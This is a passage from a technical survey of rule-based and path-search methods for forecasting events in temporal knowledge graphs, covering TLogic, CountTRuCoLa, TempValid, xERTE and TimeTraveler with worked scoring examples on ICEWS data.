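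The calculation sets no deadline for the head. A consultation the day after the call and one five months later both count as successes, so 0.57 isn't the chance of a consultation on any particular day. A call is more likely to count as a failure if it comes near the end of the training data, because little time remains for a consultation to follow, or if no newspaper reported the consultation that followed. The second case is the problem of missing facts that Galárraga and colleagues raised.

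TLogic discards rules with a confidence below 0.01 or fewer than two body groundings. Unlike AnyBURL, it doesn't add a constant to the denominator when it computes confidence, so a rule for which it finds only two groundings gets a confidence of 1.0 if the head followed both times. AnyBURL's formula would give that rule 2/7 = 0.29. A user who sees a TLogic rule with a very high confidence should therefore look up the number of cases behind it.

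### Answering the Merkel query

For the query (Merkel, consult, ?, 9 August 2014), TLogic applies the rules whose head is "consult" in descending order of confidence. For each rule, it searches the events before 9 August for groundings of the body that start with Merkel. The entity at the other end of each grounding becomes a candidate. With the telephone rule, the candidates are everyone Merkel has telephoned, including Obama. TLogic stops applying rules once it has at least 20 different candidates, so the remaining rules don't affect the forecast even if their bodies fit.

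Each rule gives each of its candidates a score:

score = a × confidence + (1 − a) × exp(−λ × age)

The age is the number of days between the query date and the earliest event in the grounding. If several groundings lead to the same candidate, TLogic uses the one whose earliest event is most recent. The parameter a sets the balance between confidence and recency, and λ sets how quickly the recency term shrinks with age. Liu and colleagues tried several values of each and got the best results on ICEWS14 with a = 0.5 and λ = 0.1. At this λ, the recency term halves about every seven days.

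They list two groundings that lead to Obama. The scores below follow from their formula and settings:

| | Telephone rule | Three-event rule |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.570 | 0.500 |
| Earliest event | 22 July | 2 May |
| Age on 9 August | 18 days | 99 days |
| exp(−0.1 × age) | 0.165 | 0.00005 |
| Score | 0.368 | 0.250 |

Recency adds almost nothing to the three-event rule's score because TLogic measures the rule's age from the expression of intent in May. The rule's latest event, Obama's consultation of Merkel on 29 July, was only 11 days old. If TLogic measured age from that event, the score would be 0.416 instead of 0.250. This formula puts long chains of events at a disadvantage even when they end shortly before the query.

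For 880 of the 26,444 test queries on ICEWS14 (3.3 percent), no rule body matches the past events. Another 15 queries involve a relation for which TLogic has learned no rules. In both cases, TLogic ranks entities by how often they were the object of that relation in the training data. This forecast is simple to explain, but it ignores the subject of the query. For a query about whom Merkel will consult, TLogic would rank highest the entities consulted most often in the training data, regardless of who consulted them.

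### Combining several rules

Obama now has two scores, and TLogic needs one to rank him by. Betz, Meilicke and Stuckenschmidt (2025), in *Rule-Based Knowledge Graph Completion*, call this the confidence aggregation problem. TLogic uses a method called noisy-or, which treats each score as the chance that the rule is right and assumes that the rules succeed or fail independently. The telephone rule is then wrong with probability 1 − 0.368 = 0.632 and the three-event rule with probability 0.750. The chance that both are wrong is 0.632 × 0.750 = 0.474, so Obama's combined score is:

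1 − (1 − 0.368) × (1 − 0.250) ≈ 0.526

The full calculation may include other rules that also predict Obama, and each one would raise the total. Another rule with a score of 0.30 would bring it to 0.668.

The ranking of candidates depends on both rule confidence and the age of the evidence. If a rule with a confidence of 0.20 proposed Hollande because of an event on 8 August, his score would be 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.905 = 0.552, ahead of Obama's 0.526. An analyst who saw only the confidences, 0.57 and 0.50 for Obama against 0.20 for Hollande, would expect the opposite order. A complete explanation of a TLogic forecast therefore has to include the age of the evidence as well as the rules.

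Liu and colleagues intend the combined score to be a probability. But half of each rule's score comes from a decay curve that they chose for its ranking performance, so a score of 0.526 doesn't mean Merkel has a 53 percent chance of consulting Obama. The assumption that the rules are independent is also doubtful here, because both depend on two leaders who are often in contact. Overlapping rules can inflate the total.

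AnyBURL avoids this by ranking candidates by their highest rule score, using the next-highest only to break ties. Meilicke and colleagues compared this method with noisy-or on five datasets without timestamps. Noisy-or lowered Hits@1 by 25.5 percentage points on FB15, which contains many redundant relations, but by only 1.2 points on a version of YAGO. Taking the maximum has the opposite weakness, because a candidate gets no extra credit when a second, unrelated rule supports it.

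*Rule Learning over Knowledge Graphs* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a compromise that groups similar rules, takes the highest score in each group and combines those scores with noisy-or. If the telephone and three-event rules were in the same group, Obama's score would be 0.368. Liu and colleagues don't report testing TLogic with either alternative, so it isn't clear how much noisy-or helps or harms its forecasts.

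*TILP* (2024), which introduces a rule learner for completion, criticises StreamLearner and TLogic for estimating each rule's confidence separately, without considering how the rules interact. Learning the confidences together could correct for overlap, but would make them harder to check. Anyone with the data can verify TLogic's confidence of 0.57 by counting telephone calls and later consultations.

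### Which parts of the score matter

Liu and colleagues tested the scoring formula on the ICEWS14 validation data by removing one term at a time. Confidence alone gave an MRR of 0.3869, time decay alone gave 0.4077, and the two together gave 0.4373. How recently a rule's evidence occurred was more useful than how often the rule had been right. They also chose the settings on this data, which slightly favours the combination. The version with time decay alone still depends indirectly on the confidences, because TLogic applies the rules in order of confidence until it has enough candidates.

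Liu and colleagues report a Hits@1 of 0.3515 for time decay alone, higher than the 0.3434 for the full formula, but the 0.3515 looks like a misprint. They also report a Hits@3 of 0.4820 and a Hits@10 of 0.6051 for time decay alone. With these figures, the MRR would be at least 0.4073, even if every other answer in the top three ranked third and every other answer in the top ten ranked tenth. The reported MRR is 0.4077, which leaves almost no room for any of those answers to have ranked higher. The MRR comparison is therefore a safer guide than the Hits@1 comparison.

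Old events improve the forecasts despite the steep time decay. TLogic's MRR was 0.3842 when it could use only the last 30 days, 0.4137 with 90 days and 0.4373 with the whole history. An event from three months ago adds almost nothing to the recency term, but it can still complete a rule's body and add half of the rule's confidence to the candidate's score, as Merkel's expression of intent in May did. Searching a long history takes a lot of memory, so Liu and colleagues limited it to 200 days on ICEWS18 and 1,000 days on ICEWS05-15.

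TLogic samples its walks at random, so two training runs can produce different rules. Overall accuracy was stable across five runs, with a standard deviation of 0.0012 in MRR, but two sets of rules could reach the same accuracy and still give different reasons for the Merkel forecast. Once the rules are fixed, the same query always produces the same candidates and scores.

### Using the rules on new data

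Donald Trump appears in ICEWS18 but not in ICEWS14. An embedding model trained on ICEWS14 has no vector for him, so it would need retraining to make forecasts about him. TLogic's rules contain no names, so they can apply to him as soon as the graph includes some of his past events. If he telephones another leader, TLogic can apply the telephone rule and list that leader as a candidate for someone he will consult.

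Liu and colleagues tested this by learning rules on one dataset and applying them to another. They ran the same test with AnyBURL, which ignores dates and keeps some names in its rules. The table compares the MRR of transferred rules with that of rules learned from the target dataset's training data.

| Rules learned on | Tested on | TLogic | AnyBURL |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICEWS14 | ICEWS14 | 0.4304 | 0.2967 |
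| ICEWS05-15 | ICEWS14 | 0.4253 | 0.2664 |
| ICEWS18 | ICEWS18 | 0.2982 | 0.2277 |
| ICEWS14 | ICEWS18 | 0.2915 | 0.1546 |

The last two rows are the harder test, because ICEWS18 has more than three times as many entities as ICEWS14. TLogic lost only 2 percent of its MRR when it used rules from 2014, while AnyBURL lost 32 percent. The rules from ICEWS05-15 came from events up to August 2012 and worked almost as well on 2014 data as rules learned from that year. This suggests that TLogic's rules describe how political events tend to follow one another, not just the habits of particular leaders in a single year.

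Liu and colleagues conclude that information about time is essential for this kind of transfer. Their experiment can't establish that, because AnyBURL's rules differ from TLogic's both in lacking time constraints and in sometimes containing names. Meilicke and colleagues note that rules with names carry over only if those names also appear in the new data. Testing TLogic without time constraints, or AnyBURL without names, would show which difference matters more.

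The test conditions are also favourable. All three datasets come from ICEWS and use the same names for types of event, so a rule about "consult" and "discuss by telephone" has the same meaning in each. The same rules would never apply on WIKI because its relations are different. TLogic also reads the new dataset's past events before each forecast. It transfers only the rules and their confidences, so the evidence for a forecast about Trump still has to come from Trump's own history.

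Leaving out names can also make a rule too general, since one learned mostly from heads of government applies equally to a police force or a company. *Temporal Knowledge Graph Hyperedge Forecasting* (2025) extends TLogic by adding entity categories to the rules, so that each rule applies only to relevant entities. If a dataset has no categories, a language model generates them. An analyst checking such a forecast also has to check the categories, because a wrong one could prevent the right rule from applying.

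## Which temporal patterns can rules show, and which do they miss?

TLogic's rules give the order of events but not the time between them, and TLogic applies the same decay curve to every rule. Other rule learners let a rule include a named entity, a count of past events or the length of an interval. An analyst can find a pattern in the mined rules only if the learner can express it.

### Recurrence

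The simplest temporal pattern is that a fact recurs. For example, if A consulted B, A will consult B again. Gastinger and colleagues built CountTRuCoLa, the model behind the Alexis T. forecast, from rules with at most one fact in the body. The table shows their four rule types with examples.

| Type | What it uses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| xy-rule | An earlier fact about the same two entities | If x dated y, x will become engaged to y |
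| c-rule | An earlier fact linking the subject to a named entity | If x's birthplace is Amsterdam, x will study at the University of Amsterdam |
| f-rule | The subject's usual choice | Kim eats pizza |
| z-rule | Everyone's usual choice | People eat pizza |

A recurrence rule is an xy-rule with the same relation in its body and head. The f-rules and z-rules have no body, so they need no past event to fire, and their confidences are shares of training events. If the training data contain 40 consultations by Merkel, 8 of them with Obama, the f-rule gives Obama 8/(40 + 10) = 0.16, where 10 is the smoothing constant selected for ICEWS14. The z-rule uses everyone's consultations, and the model multiplies the z-rule's score by 0.1.

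Gastinger and colleagues tested each type on its own. These are the MRRs:

| Rules used | WIKI | ICEWS14 |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrence rules only | 0.826 | 0.356 |
| All xy-rules | 0.825 | 0.428 |
| c-rules only | 0.296 | 0.252 |
| f-rules only | 0.675 | 0.340 |
| z-rules only | 0.141 | 0.141 |
| All four types | 0.826 | 0.450 |

On WIKI, predicting whatever was true recently is as accurate as using the whole model. Forecasting the political events in ICEWS14 requires other rules too, and recurrence rules gave the top candidate its highest score in only about a fifth of the queries.

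The f-rules alone reach three quarters of the full model's MRR on ICEWS14, although they ignore all dates. "Merkel often consults Obama" may be the real reason for a forecast, but it describes a habit rather than a pattern in time. Removing the f-rules from the full model lowers its MRR by only 0.015, because other rules often propose the same candidates.

### One event preparing another

Many mined rules link two different kinds of event. Liu and colleagues report one from ICEWS14, with a confidence of 0.818, in which B expresses an intent to ease sanctions on A, and A later shares information with B. The rule behind the Alexis T. forecast has the same form. It predicts that a politician who has expressed an intent to meet someone will later consult that person, but CountTRuCoLa gave it a confidence of only 0.17.

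TLogic's 0.57 and CountTRuCoLa's 0.17 measure different things. TLogic counts a success if the rule's head follows on any later date. CountTRuCoLa takes each date on which the politician consulted somebody and checks whether the person named in the rule was among those consulted. If a politician last expressed an intent to meet someone four days ago and consults somebody today, 0.17 is the estimated chance that this person is among those consulted. The higher figure for TLogic's telephone rule therefore does not show that a call is three times as informative.

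Both rules apply only if the two parties have already had contact. To predict a first contact, a model needs either a chain through a third party or a rule that contains names, like the c-rules. *TR-Rules* (Li, E and colleagues, 2023) calls rules with names "acyclic" because their bodies don't connect the subject to the answer. Its example is a rule that someone who majors in education will work as a teacher.

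They mine these rules with 5,000 random walks on ICEWS14, compared with 200 for other rules, and halve their confidences. Gastinger and colleagues found that c-rules added little on this dataset, as leaving them out lowered MRR only from 0.450 to 0.448.

### Ordered sequences

The most confident rule that Liu and colleagues print has three events in its body:

(E₁, demonstrate or rally, E₂, T₄) ← (E₁, riot, E₂, T₁) ∧ (E₂, make statement, E₁, T₂) ∧ (E₁, riot, E₂, T₃), with T₁ ≤ T₂ ≤ T₃ < T₄

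Suppose E₁ is a group of protesters and E₂ a government. The protesters riot, the government makes a statement to them, and they riot again. The rule predicts, with a confidence of 0.963, that they will later demonstrate against the government. It describes an exchange between two parties, which a list of influential events would not make clear.

The rule doesn't fully determine the order of events. Its ≤ signs allow all three events in the body to have the same date, and ICEWS14 doesn't record which came first within a day.

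The high confidence also doesn't show that the sequence matters, because protesters who riot once may go on to demonstrate almost as often. An analyst would have to compare this rule with the shorter rule "riot, then demonstrate" to find out what the statement and the second riot add. Comparing it with a rule that has the same events in a different order would test whether the order matters.

Liu and colleagues tested rules of each length separately on the ICEWS14 validation data. The MRR was 0.4116 for one-event rules and 0.4097 for three-event rules, but only 0.1563 for two-event rules. Using all lengths together gave an MRR of 0.4373.

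Two-event rules did poorly because their bodies have to pass through a third party, as in the military aid rule described earlier, and such chains are rarer. A three-event body can go back and forth between the same two parties, as in the riot rule. Much of the value of three-event rules may come from such repeated contact, which a model could also measure by counting.

Gastinger and colleagues compared TLogic on the test data with and without its longer rules. Their version of ICEWS14 has a different split from the one Liu and colleagues used.

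| Dataset | TLogic, one-fact bodies | TLogic, full length | CountTRuCoLa |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICEWS14 | 0.407 | 0.425 | 0.450 |
| YAGO | 0.764 | 0.765 | 0.909 |
| GDELT | 0.200 | 0.198 | 0.238 |

Longer rules help on ICEWS14, make almost no difference on YAGO and slightly lower the MRR on GDELT, where rules were limited to two facts. Gastinger and colleagues argue that long bodies also increase the risk of overfitting and are harder to interpret. CountTRuCoLa gains more by adding detail to one-fact rules, but it also combines scores differently, so the table doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the rules themselves.

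Huang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence is not Timeless*, offer another explanation for TLogic's low score on YAGO. TLogic learns only rules whose bodies connect the subject to the answer, and they believe that some relations in YAGO need other forms of rule. This is unlikely to be the main reason, because TLogic can express recurrence, and a simple baseline that predicts only that facts recur has an MRR of 0.909 on YAGO.

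### Fading relevance

An expression of intent to meet may matter for a week, while a trade agreement may matter for years. TLogic's shared decay rate can't represent this difference. CountTRuCoLa fits a separate curve for each xy-rule and c-rule:

f = α × (2^(−λ(d − 1)) + φ) / (1 + φ)

Here d is the number of time steps since the body last held. The parameter α is the value after one step, λ sets how fast the curve falls, and φ sets how much remains in the long run. With α = 0.30, λ = 0.5 and φ = 0.2, the value is:

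- After one step: 0.30 × (1 + 0.2) / 1.2 = 0.30
- After four steps: 0.30 × (0.354 + 0.2) / 1.2 ≈ 0.138
- After a very long time: 0.30 × 0.2 / 1.2 = 0.05

If λ were 0, the value would stay at 0.30 forever. If φ were 0, it would fall towards zero.

With λ = 0.5, the part that fades halves every two time steps, or every two days in ICEWS14, two years in WIKI and half an hour in GDELT. Comparing decay rates across datasets therefore requires converting them to the same unit of time.

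CountTRuCoLa fits its parameters to what happened after each past occurrence of the rule body. Gastinger and colleagues plot three of the learned curves. One drops steeply to almost zero, one declines slowly, and one levels off well above zero.

Fitting a separate curve for each rule improves the forecasts. With the same fixed parameters for all rules, MRR on ICEWS14 was 0.380. Giving each rule its own α raised it to 0.428, and fitting all the parameters raised it to 0.450. On WIKI, the figures were 0.779, 0.806 and 0.826.

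TempValid, the model Huang and colleagues introduce, starts with rules mined by TLogic's method and learns a weight c and a decay rate β for each:

score = c × exp(−β × age)

In their illustration, Obama has expressed an intent to meet Emmanuel Macron and has cooperated economically with Merkel. The rules that predict a visit from these events have confidences of 0.8 and 0.5. If the rules share a decay rate and the events are equally old, Macron always ranks first. Suppose instead that the decay rate β is 0.10 for the intent rule and 0.01 for the cooperation rule. After two days, Macron scores 0.65 and Merkel 0.49. After ten days, Macron scores 0.29 and Merkel 0.45, so Merkel ranks first even though no new event has occurred.

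TempValid learns all these numbers together by comparing correct facts with two kinds of wrong examples. Some have a wrong entity that the rules also propose, and others have the right entities at the wrong time. Because TempValid adds the scores of all the rules that fire, c is no longer the share of cases in which a rule was right. A reader can still see how much each rule contributed, but can't verify a weight by counting past events.

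Huang and colleagues report an MRR of 0.458 for TempValid on ICEWS14, compared with 0.425 for TLogic. Gastinger and colleagues ran TempValid's published code and obtained nearly the same figure, 0.455. On YAGO, they obtained 0.467 instead of the reported 0.797 and couldn't determine why. The ICEWS14 result is therefore better evidence for learned decay rates than the YAGO result.

TempValid's curve and CountTRuCoLa's recency curve can only fall as the evidence ages, so neither can represent an event that becomes likely after a particular delay, such as a summit held a year after the previous one.

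### Accumulation and persistence

Ten telephone calls in a month may be stronger evidence of a coming consultation than one call. TLogic ignores the difference when it applies a rule, because it uses only the most recent grounding for each candidate. CountTRuCoLa adds a second term to each rule's confidence:

g = ρ × n / W + κ / d, limited to the range from −γ to γ

The count n is how many of the last W time steps the body held on. W is the same for every rule and is 50 days on ICEWS14. The parameter ρ sets how much each occurrence adds, κ makes a correction that is largest when the latest occurrence is recent, and γ limits the size of the whole term.

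For example, take ρ = 0.5, κ = −0.02 and γ = 0.10, and suppose the last call was four days ago. One call in the window gives g = 0.5 × 1/50 − 0.02/4 = 0.005. Ten calls give 0.095. Twenty would give 0.195, but the limit γ reduces this to 0.10. Adding the recency value of 0.138 from above gives confidences of about 0.14, 0.23 and 0.24.

In the Alexis T. forecast, the recency term was 0.171 and the frequency term −0.001, so the rule's score came almost entirely from how recent the single event was. The overall results follow the same pattern:

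| Confidence function | WIKI | ICEWS14 |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed value per rule | 0.680 | 0.399 |
| Frequency only | 0.686 | 0.434 |
| Recency only | 0.811 | 0.447 |
| Both | 0.826 | 0.450 |

The frequency term counts only events within the window, so it also partly reflects recency. Its strong result on ICEWS14 therefore doesn't come from frequency alone.

Repeated events also cause a problem when a learner estimates a rule's confidence. In *TR-Rules*, Li and colleagues consider the rule that an intent to negotiate leads to a visit. Suppose a US envoy expresses this intent towards China on days 1, 3 and 6 and visits on days 2 and 7. TLogic gives the rule a confidence of 1 because a visit follows all three expressions of intent. But it counts the day 7 visit twice, once for day 3 and once for day 6, although those two expressions may have led to the visit together.

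Li and colleagues call this temporal redundancy. They divide the timeline at each visit and count at most one success per window. The windows ending on days 2 and 7 each contain an expression of intent, so there are two successes. Li and colleagues report a corrected confidence of 1/2, but two successes for three expressions of intent give 2/3.

This correction stops repeated events from inflating a rule's confidence, but it doesn't measure whether two expressions of intent are stronger evidence than one. When TR-Rules answers a query, it scores candidates with TLogic's formula, which ignores the number of groundings.

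MTLearn can express a different pattern, in which something continues without a break. Wang and colleagues write its rules in a form of metric temporal logic, a language with operators for stretches of time. They mined this rule from ICEWS18:

ProvideHumanitarianAid(x, z) ← ⊟[1,3] DemobilizeArmedForces(x, y) ∧ ⊟[1,2] UseUnconventionalViolence(y, z)

The symbol ⊟[1,3] means "continuously between 1 and 3 days in the past". If x was demobilising y's armed forces on each of the last three days and y used unconventional violence against z on each of the last two, the rule predicts that x will provide humanitarian aid to z. Unlike TLogic's rules, it specifies exactly how far back in time each condition must hold.

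The rules MTLearn mines don't use metric temporal logic's operators for "sometime", "since" and "until". A single condition can therefore require violence on both of the last two days, but it can't require violence on at least one of them. On the ICEWS datasets, the search window is ten days, so no rule can connect events further apart than that.

These more exact rules did not produce better forecasts. MTLearn's MRR was 0.428 on ICEWS14 and 0.288 on ICEWS18, compared with 0.430 and 0.298 for TLogic. The two models also combine scores differently, so the rule language may not be the reason for MTLearn's lower MRR.

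Wang and colleagues also tested MTLearn on six artificial graphs generated from known rules. For 84 to 100 percent of the known rules, depending on the graph, the rules MTLearn mined reproduced every test fact that the known rule implied. MTLearn can therefore recover most patterns of the kind it can express. Nobody can run the same check on ICEWS because its true rules, if it has any, are unknown.

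### Intervals and event times

Some facts, such as holding an office or belonging to a party, have a beginning and an end. TILP and its successor TEILP learn rules for such facts, but neither is designed to predict the next entity. TILP completes missing entities within a known period, and TEILP predicts missing dates. *TEILP* (Xiong, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses TILP's relations between two intervals, in which one comes before, overlaps or comes after the other.

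They show a rule for dating a politician's membership of a party, mined from a version of YAGO with start and end years. Their example is David Davis, a US Supreme Court justice and member of the Republican Party. The rule uses three other facts:

- Nathaniel Banks belonged to the Republican Party from 1857 to 1875.
- Banks was an independent from 1875 to 1877.
- Davis was an independent from 1872 to 1886.

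Banks's Republican period comes before his independent period, which overlaps with Davis's. From this, TEILP predicts that Davis was a Republican from 1863 to 1871. The dataset gives 1854 to 1870, so the predicted start is nine years late and the end is one year late. The prediction relies on facts from after Davis joined the party, which a forecaster in 1854 would not have had.

To predict a date from a rule, TEILP learns the distribution of the time gap between two events. The gap between a person's birth and death, for example, has a different distribution from the gap between birth and graduation. These distributions can also change over the centuries as people live longer. Unlike a decay curve, a distribution can peak at any delay, so it can represent an event that tends to happen about 22 years after another.

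TEILP also forecasts the dates of future events from past ones. On ICEWS14, its average error was 24.9 days, compared with 26.8 for a standard decision-tree method. When it filled in dates across the whole year, its average error was 70.1 days. The rules make these dates easier to explain, but the dates are rough. A neural network also sets the weights that select among relations, interval types and rule lengths, so a printed rule doesn't show why the model selected it.

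The usual forecasting datasets don't allow this kind of reasoning, because WIKI and YAGO store a period in office as separate yearly facts. CountTRuCoLa's window on WIKI is only three years, so its recurrence rule gives the same confidence to a president in the fourth year of office as to one in the eighth, and it can't learn that a term limit rules out a ninth.

### Limits of current rule languages

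The body of every rule described here lists facts that must hold, so no rule can have the absence of an event as a condition, such as "A and B have had no contact for two months" or "A did not reply to the threat". Time decay partly captures absence, because a candidate's score falls as the time since the last contact grows.

Noisy-or makes it hard for any rule to lower a candidate's score, since every positive rule score raises the total. In TLogic, if A breaks off relations with B, the new event can't lower B's score. CountTRuCoLa's frequency term can be negative, but it only adjusts its own rule's score.

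A rule language with negation could express the absence of an event, but an event missing from the data may have happened without anyone recording it.

On ICEWS14, CountTRuCoLa gives little weight to the combined effect of many weak influences. If 100 independent rules each gave a candidate a score of 0.01, noisy-or would combine them into 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63. CountTRuCoLa uses only the ten highest scores, each weighted 0.8 times as much as the one before, so the total is about 0.04.

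Gastinger and colleagues had a good reason for this limit, since overlapping rules inflate noisy-or scores. With 100 rules and no reduction, the top candidate's average score was 0.566, but it was correct for only 34.0 percent of queries. With ten rules and the reduction, its average score was 0.422 and it was correct for 35.9 percent.

TempValid adds up the contributions of all the rules that fire and learns their weights together, which lets it correct for some overlap between rules. But an explanation with hundreds of small contributions would be almost as hard to use as an embedding vector.

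GDELT contains patterns on several time scales, including short bursts of repeated news coverage and slower reactions, such as one country criticising another for a military action. CountTRuCoLa uses one curve per rule and one window for the whole dataset. Its GDELT window of 200 steps covers 50 hours, so a reaction a week later falls outside it.

The length of the window matters. CountTRuCoLa's MRR was 0.203 with the default settings, which have a ten-step window and also include c-rules, and 0.238 with the selected settings. The recurrence baseline still did better, at 0.245. Gastinger and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of separating the two patterns, but didn't test the explanation directly. They suggest combining recent events with a summary of longer-term history in one confidence function, which would extend the language.

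### Limits of the data

A better rule language can't separate an event from its news coverage if the dataset records both in the same way. When several outlets report one criticism over an afternoon, GDELT may record it as several. A rule mined from these records could accurately predict the next entry but describe how news spreads rather than how governments behave.

Rules can also miss a pattern when facts are missing from the graph. *INFER*, a 2025 paper that combines rules with a neural model, criticises existing methods for searching for exact matches in incomplete graphs. A rule with three events in its body can't fire if one of them is missing. If each event had an independent 80 percent chance of being recorded, all three would be present only 51 percent of the time, while a one-event rule could still fire 80 percent of the time. This may be one reason why short rules do so well.

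Rules can't show causes that are missing from the graph. Food prices, public opinion and private negotiations can all lead to political events, but a dataset of reported interactions doesn't contain them. For example, a rise in bread prices could cause the riots, the government's statement and the later demonstration in TLogic's rule. The rule would still predict the demonstration, because the riots would still come first, but a government couldn't use it to work out whether changing its statement would prevent a demonstration.

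## How do path-search and attention models pick out their evidence?

A rule learner such as TLogic fixes its rules before a query arrives and then looks for past events that match them. Path-search and attention models, which have no list of rules, start from the subject of the query, follow its links to earlier events, and use a neural network to choose the links or weight them. People can read the events, but the network works with vectors, as RE-GCN does. In some of these models the vectors only select and weight the evidence, while in others they also produce the final score.

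### How xERTE spreads attention

For each query, xERTE builds a small graph in which every node is an entity paired with a date, so (Obama, 22 July) and (Obama, 1 August) are separate nodes. For the Merkel query, the graph starts with the node (Merkel, 9 August) and grows in three rounds.

**Sampling.** Each round adds facts that link the existing nodes to other entities on earlier dates, so every chain runs backward in time. From (Obama, 22 July), for example, the model can reach only events before 22 July. The sampling favours recent events, using the same exponential formula as TLogic's walks. Han and colleagues compared sampling methods on ICEWS14, leaving out facts about entities missing from the training data. The exponential formula gave an MRR of 0.416, compared with 0.398 when the model always took the latest events and 0.363 when it sampled all earlier events equally.

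**Weighting the links.** The network computes a raw score for each link from a later node v to an earlier node u:

sᵥᵤ = [W₁(hᵥ ‖ p ‖ hₛ ‖ pᵣ)] · [W₂(hᵤ ‖ p ‖ hₛ ‖ pᵣ)]

Here hᵥ and hᵤ are the vectors of the two nodes, and p is the vector of the relation between them. The vectors hₛ and pᵣ belong to the query's subject and relation, W₁ and W₂ are trained matrices, and ‖ joins vectors end to end. Because the query is part of the formula, a telephone call can count for a lot when the query relation is "consult" and for little when it is "accuse". The model then converts the raw scores into attention weights that add up to 1 over all the sampled links from v:

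αᵥᵤ = exp(sᵥᵤ) / (sum of exp(s) over the links from v)

**Passing attention on.** The starting node has an attention of 1. In each round, a node passes its attention to earlier nodes in proportion to the weights:

aᵤ = Σ αᵥᵤ × aᵥ

The sum runs over the later nodes linked to u, and aᵥ is the attention of v after the previous round. A link's contribution score is the amount of attention it carries, αᵥᵤ × aᵥ. After each round, xERTE keeps a fixed number of the highest-scoring links and deletes the rest. At the end, it adds up the attention of all nodes that share an entity, whatever their dates, and ranks the entities by their totals.

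A two-round example with invented weights shows the arithmetic. As printed, the formula moves all of a node's attention to earlier nodes, so an entity reached in one round would have no attention left after the next. The example therefore gives each node found in the first round an extra link to itself, as several of the models below do.

In the first round, suppose the model samples a consultation with Hollande on 5 August, with a raw score of 1.4, and the telephone call to Obama on 22 July, with a raw score of 1.0. The weights are then about 0.6 and 0.4, which puts Hollande ahead. The second round passes this attention on:

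| From | Link | To | Weight | Attention passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hollande, 5 August (0.6) | stay | Hollande, 5 August | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| Hollande, 5 August (0.6) | telephone | Obama, 1 August | 0.4 | 0.24 |
| Hollande, 5 August (0.6) | consult | Renzi, 20 May | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| Obama, 22 July (0.4) | stay | Obama, 22 July | 0.7 | 0.28 |
| Obama, 22 July (0.4) | consult⁻¹ | Merkel, 18 July | 0.3 | 0.12 |

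Obama's two nodes add up to 0.52 and Hollande's one node has 0.30, so Obama now comes first. If the model could keep only four of these links, it would delete the one to Renzi, and his score would be 0.

Pruning can also change the winner. If the model could have kept only one link in the first round, it would have deleted the call to Obama. His score would then have been only the 0.24 that reaches him through Hollande, so Hollande would have won with 0.30.

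### Reading the Ashton forecast

For the forecast that Catherine Ashton would visit Oman, the graph starts from the node for Ashton on 9 November 2014. Han and colleagues use larger nodes to show more attention and darker links to show higher contributions. A user can look up the most heavily weighted event, her expression of intent on 4 November, trace the attention from Ashton to Oman, and repeat the addition that ranked Oman first.

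The drawing does not show why the event of 4 November received so much weight. The network computed the weight from vectors for Ashton, Oman and the two relations, all learned from the whole training period. Part of the weight may therefore reflect the training data about Oman in general.

Older events can also affect the weight indirectly. After each round, xERTE updates the node vectors, starting with the nodes furthest from the query, so that newly added events can change the vectors of nodes found earlier. Han and colleagues compare this to lowering one's profit expectations for a market leader after learning that a strong competitor has entered the market. The update improves forecasts most when the subject has few neighbours in the graph. But the drawing doesn't show how much of the weight of a link close to the query comes from events further back.

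### TimeTraveler's single path

A different approach is to train a program, called an agent, to walk from the subject to the answer. *TimeTraveler* (Sun, Zhong and colleagues, 2021) does this with reinforcement learning, which makes the agent more likely to repeat choices that led to a reward.

At each step, the agent's state consists of its current entity and date, along with the query's subject, relation and date. For the Merkel query, it starts at Merkel on 9 August. It can follow one of the 50 most recent links from its current entity or stay where it is. Like xERTE, it can't move to a later date. The walk has three steps, so an agent that reaches Obama in the first step can stay there for the other two.

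During training, the agent receives a reward only at the end of the walk:

reward = 1 + p if it ends at the correct entity, and 0 otherwise

The bonus p depends on the relation and on the age of the last event. Sun and colleagues estimate it from how often answers to that type of query appear in each recent snapshot. If p were 0.30 for yesterday's events and 0.02 for events three weeks old, a correct answer would earn 1.30 in the first case and 1.02 in the second. The agent therefore learns to search the dates where answers usually appear.

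To choose a link, the network combines the path so far with the query and computes two vectors, one for the kind of entity it should go to next and one for the kind of relation it should follow. It then scores every available link:

score = β × (match with the link's entity) + (1 − β) × (match with the link's relation)

The model converts these scores into probabilities, follows up to 100 promising paths and ranks the entities at their ends. The explanation is the path that led to the answer. Sun and colleagues print these examples from ICEWS18, all with correct answers:

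| Query (dates in 2018) | Path to the answer | β |
|---|---|---|
| Against whom will the military of the Comoros use force on 17 October? | It fought citizens with small arms on 16 October | 0.46 |
| Against whom will it use force on 26 October? | Armed rebels investigated it on 19 October | 0.54 |
| Whom will Nigeria consult on 4 October? | Muhammadu Buhari made an appeal or request to Nigeria on 1 October | 0.96 |

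The first two queries differ only in their dates, and the agent found a different correct answer for each. In the Nigerian case, β was 0.96, so the scoring formula put nearly all the weight on the match with Buhari himself and very little on the type of event. Any recent link to Buhari might have led to the same forecast, although a reader would naturally take the appeal as the reason for it. Sun and colleagues explain such cases by the information that entity vectors accumulate in training. The path accurately records where the agent went, and β helps to show how far the choice depended on a vector that nobody can interpret.

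Some paths contain more than one event. To forecast that a governor in Côte d'Ivoire would appeal to citizens, the agent went from the governor to a party member the governor had praised or endorsed, and then to citizens the party member had appealed to.

Neither that governor nor the military of the Comoros appeared in the training data. TimeTraveler gives a new entity a vector based on the average vector of trained entities that have taken part in the same relations. If asked which team the basketball player Evan Mobley will play for, it would use the average vector of the players it was trained on. The path it chooses for Mobley can therefore depend on other players' histories, which the path does not include.

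### CluSTeR's search and second ranking

Li, Jin and colleagues, who also developed RE-GCN, used path search as the first half of their model CluSTeR. *Search from History and Reason for Future* (2021) describes how an agent searches for "clues" and a second network then ranks the candidates again.

The agent's state has the same five parts as TimeTraveler's. Dates limit which actions it can take, but the network that chooses among them uses only entities and relations. The agent keeps 32 paths on the ICEWS datasets. The second stage sorts the events from these paths by date, processes each day with a graph network and combines the days with a GRU, much as RE-GCN does. It then gives every candidate a new score.

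The stages also train together. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the correct entity, plus the score that the second stage gives that entity. It therefore learns to find events that help the second stage, whether or not they would make sense to a person as reasons.

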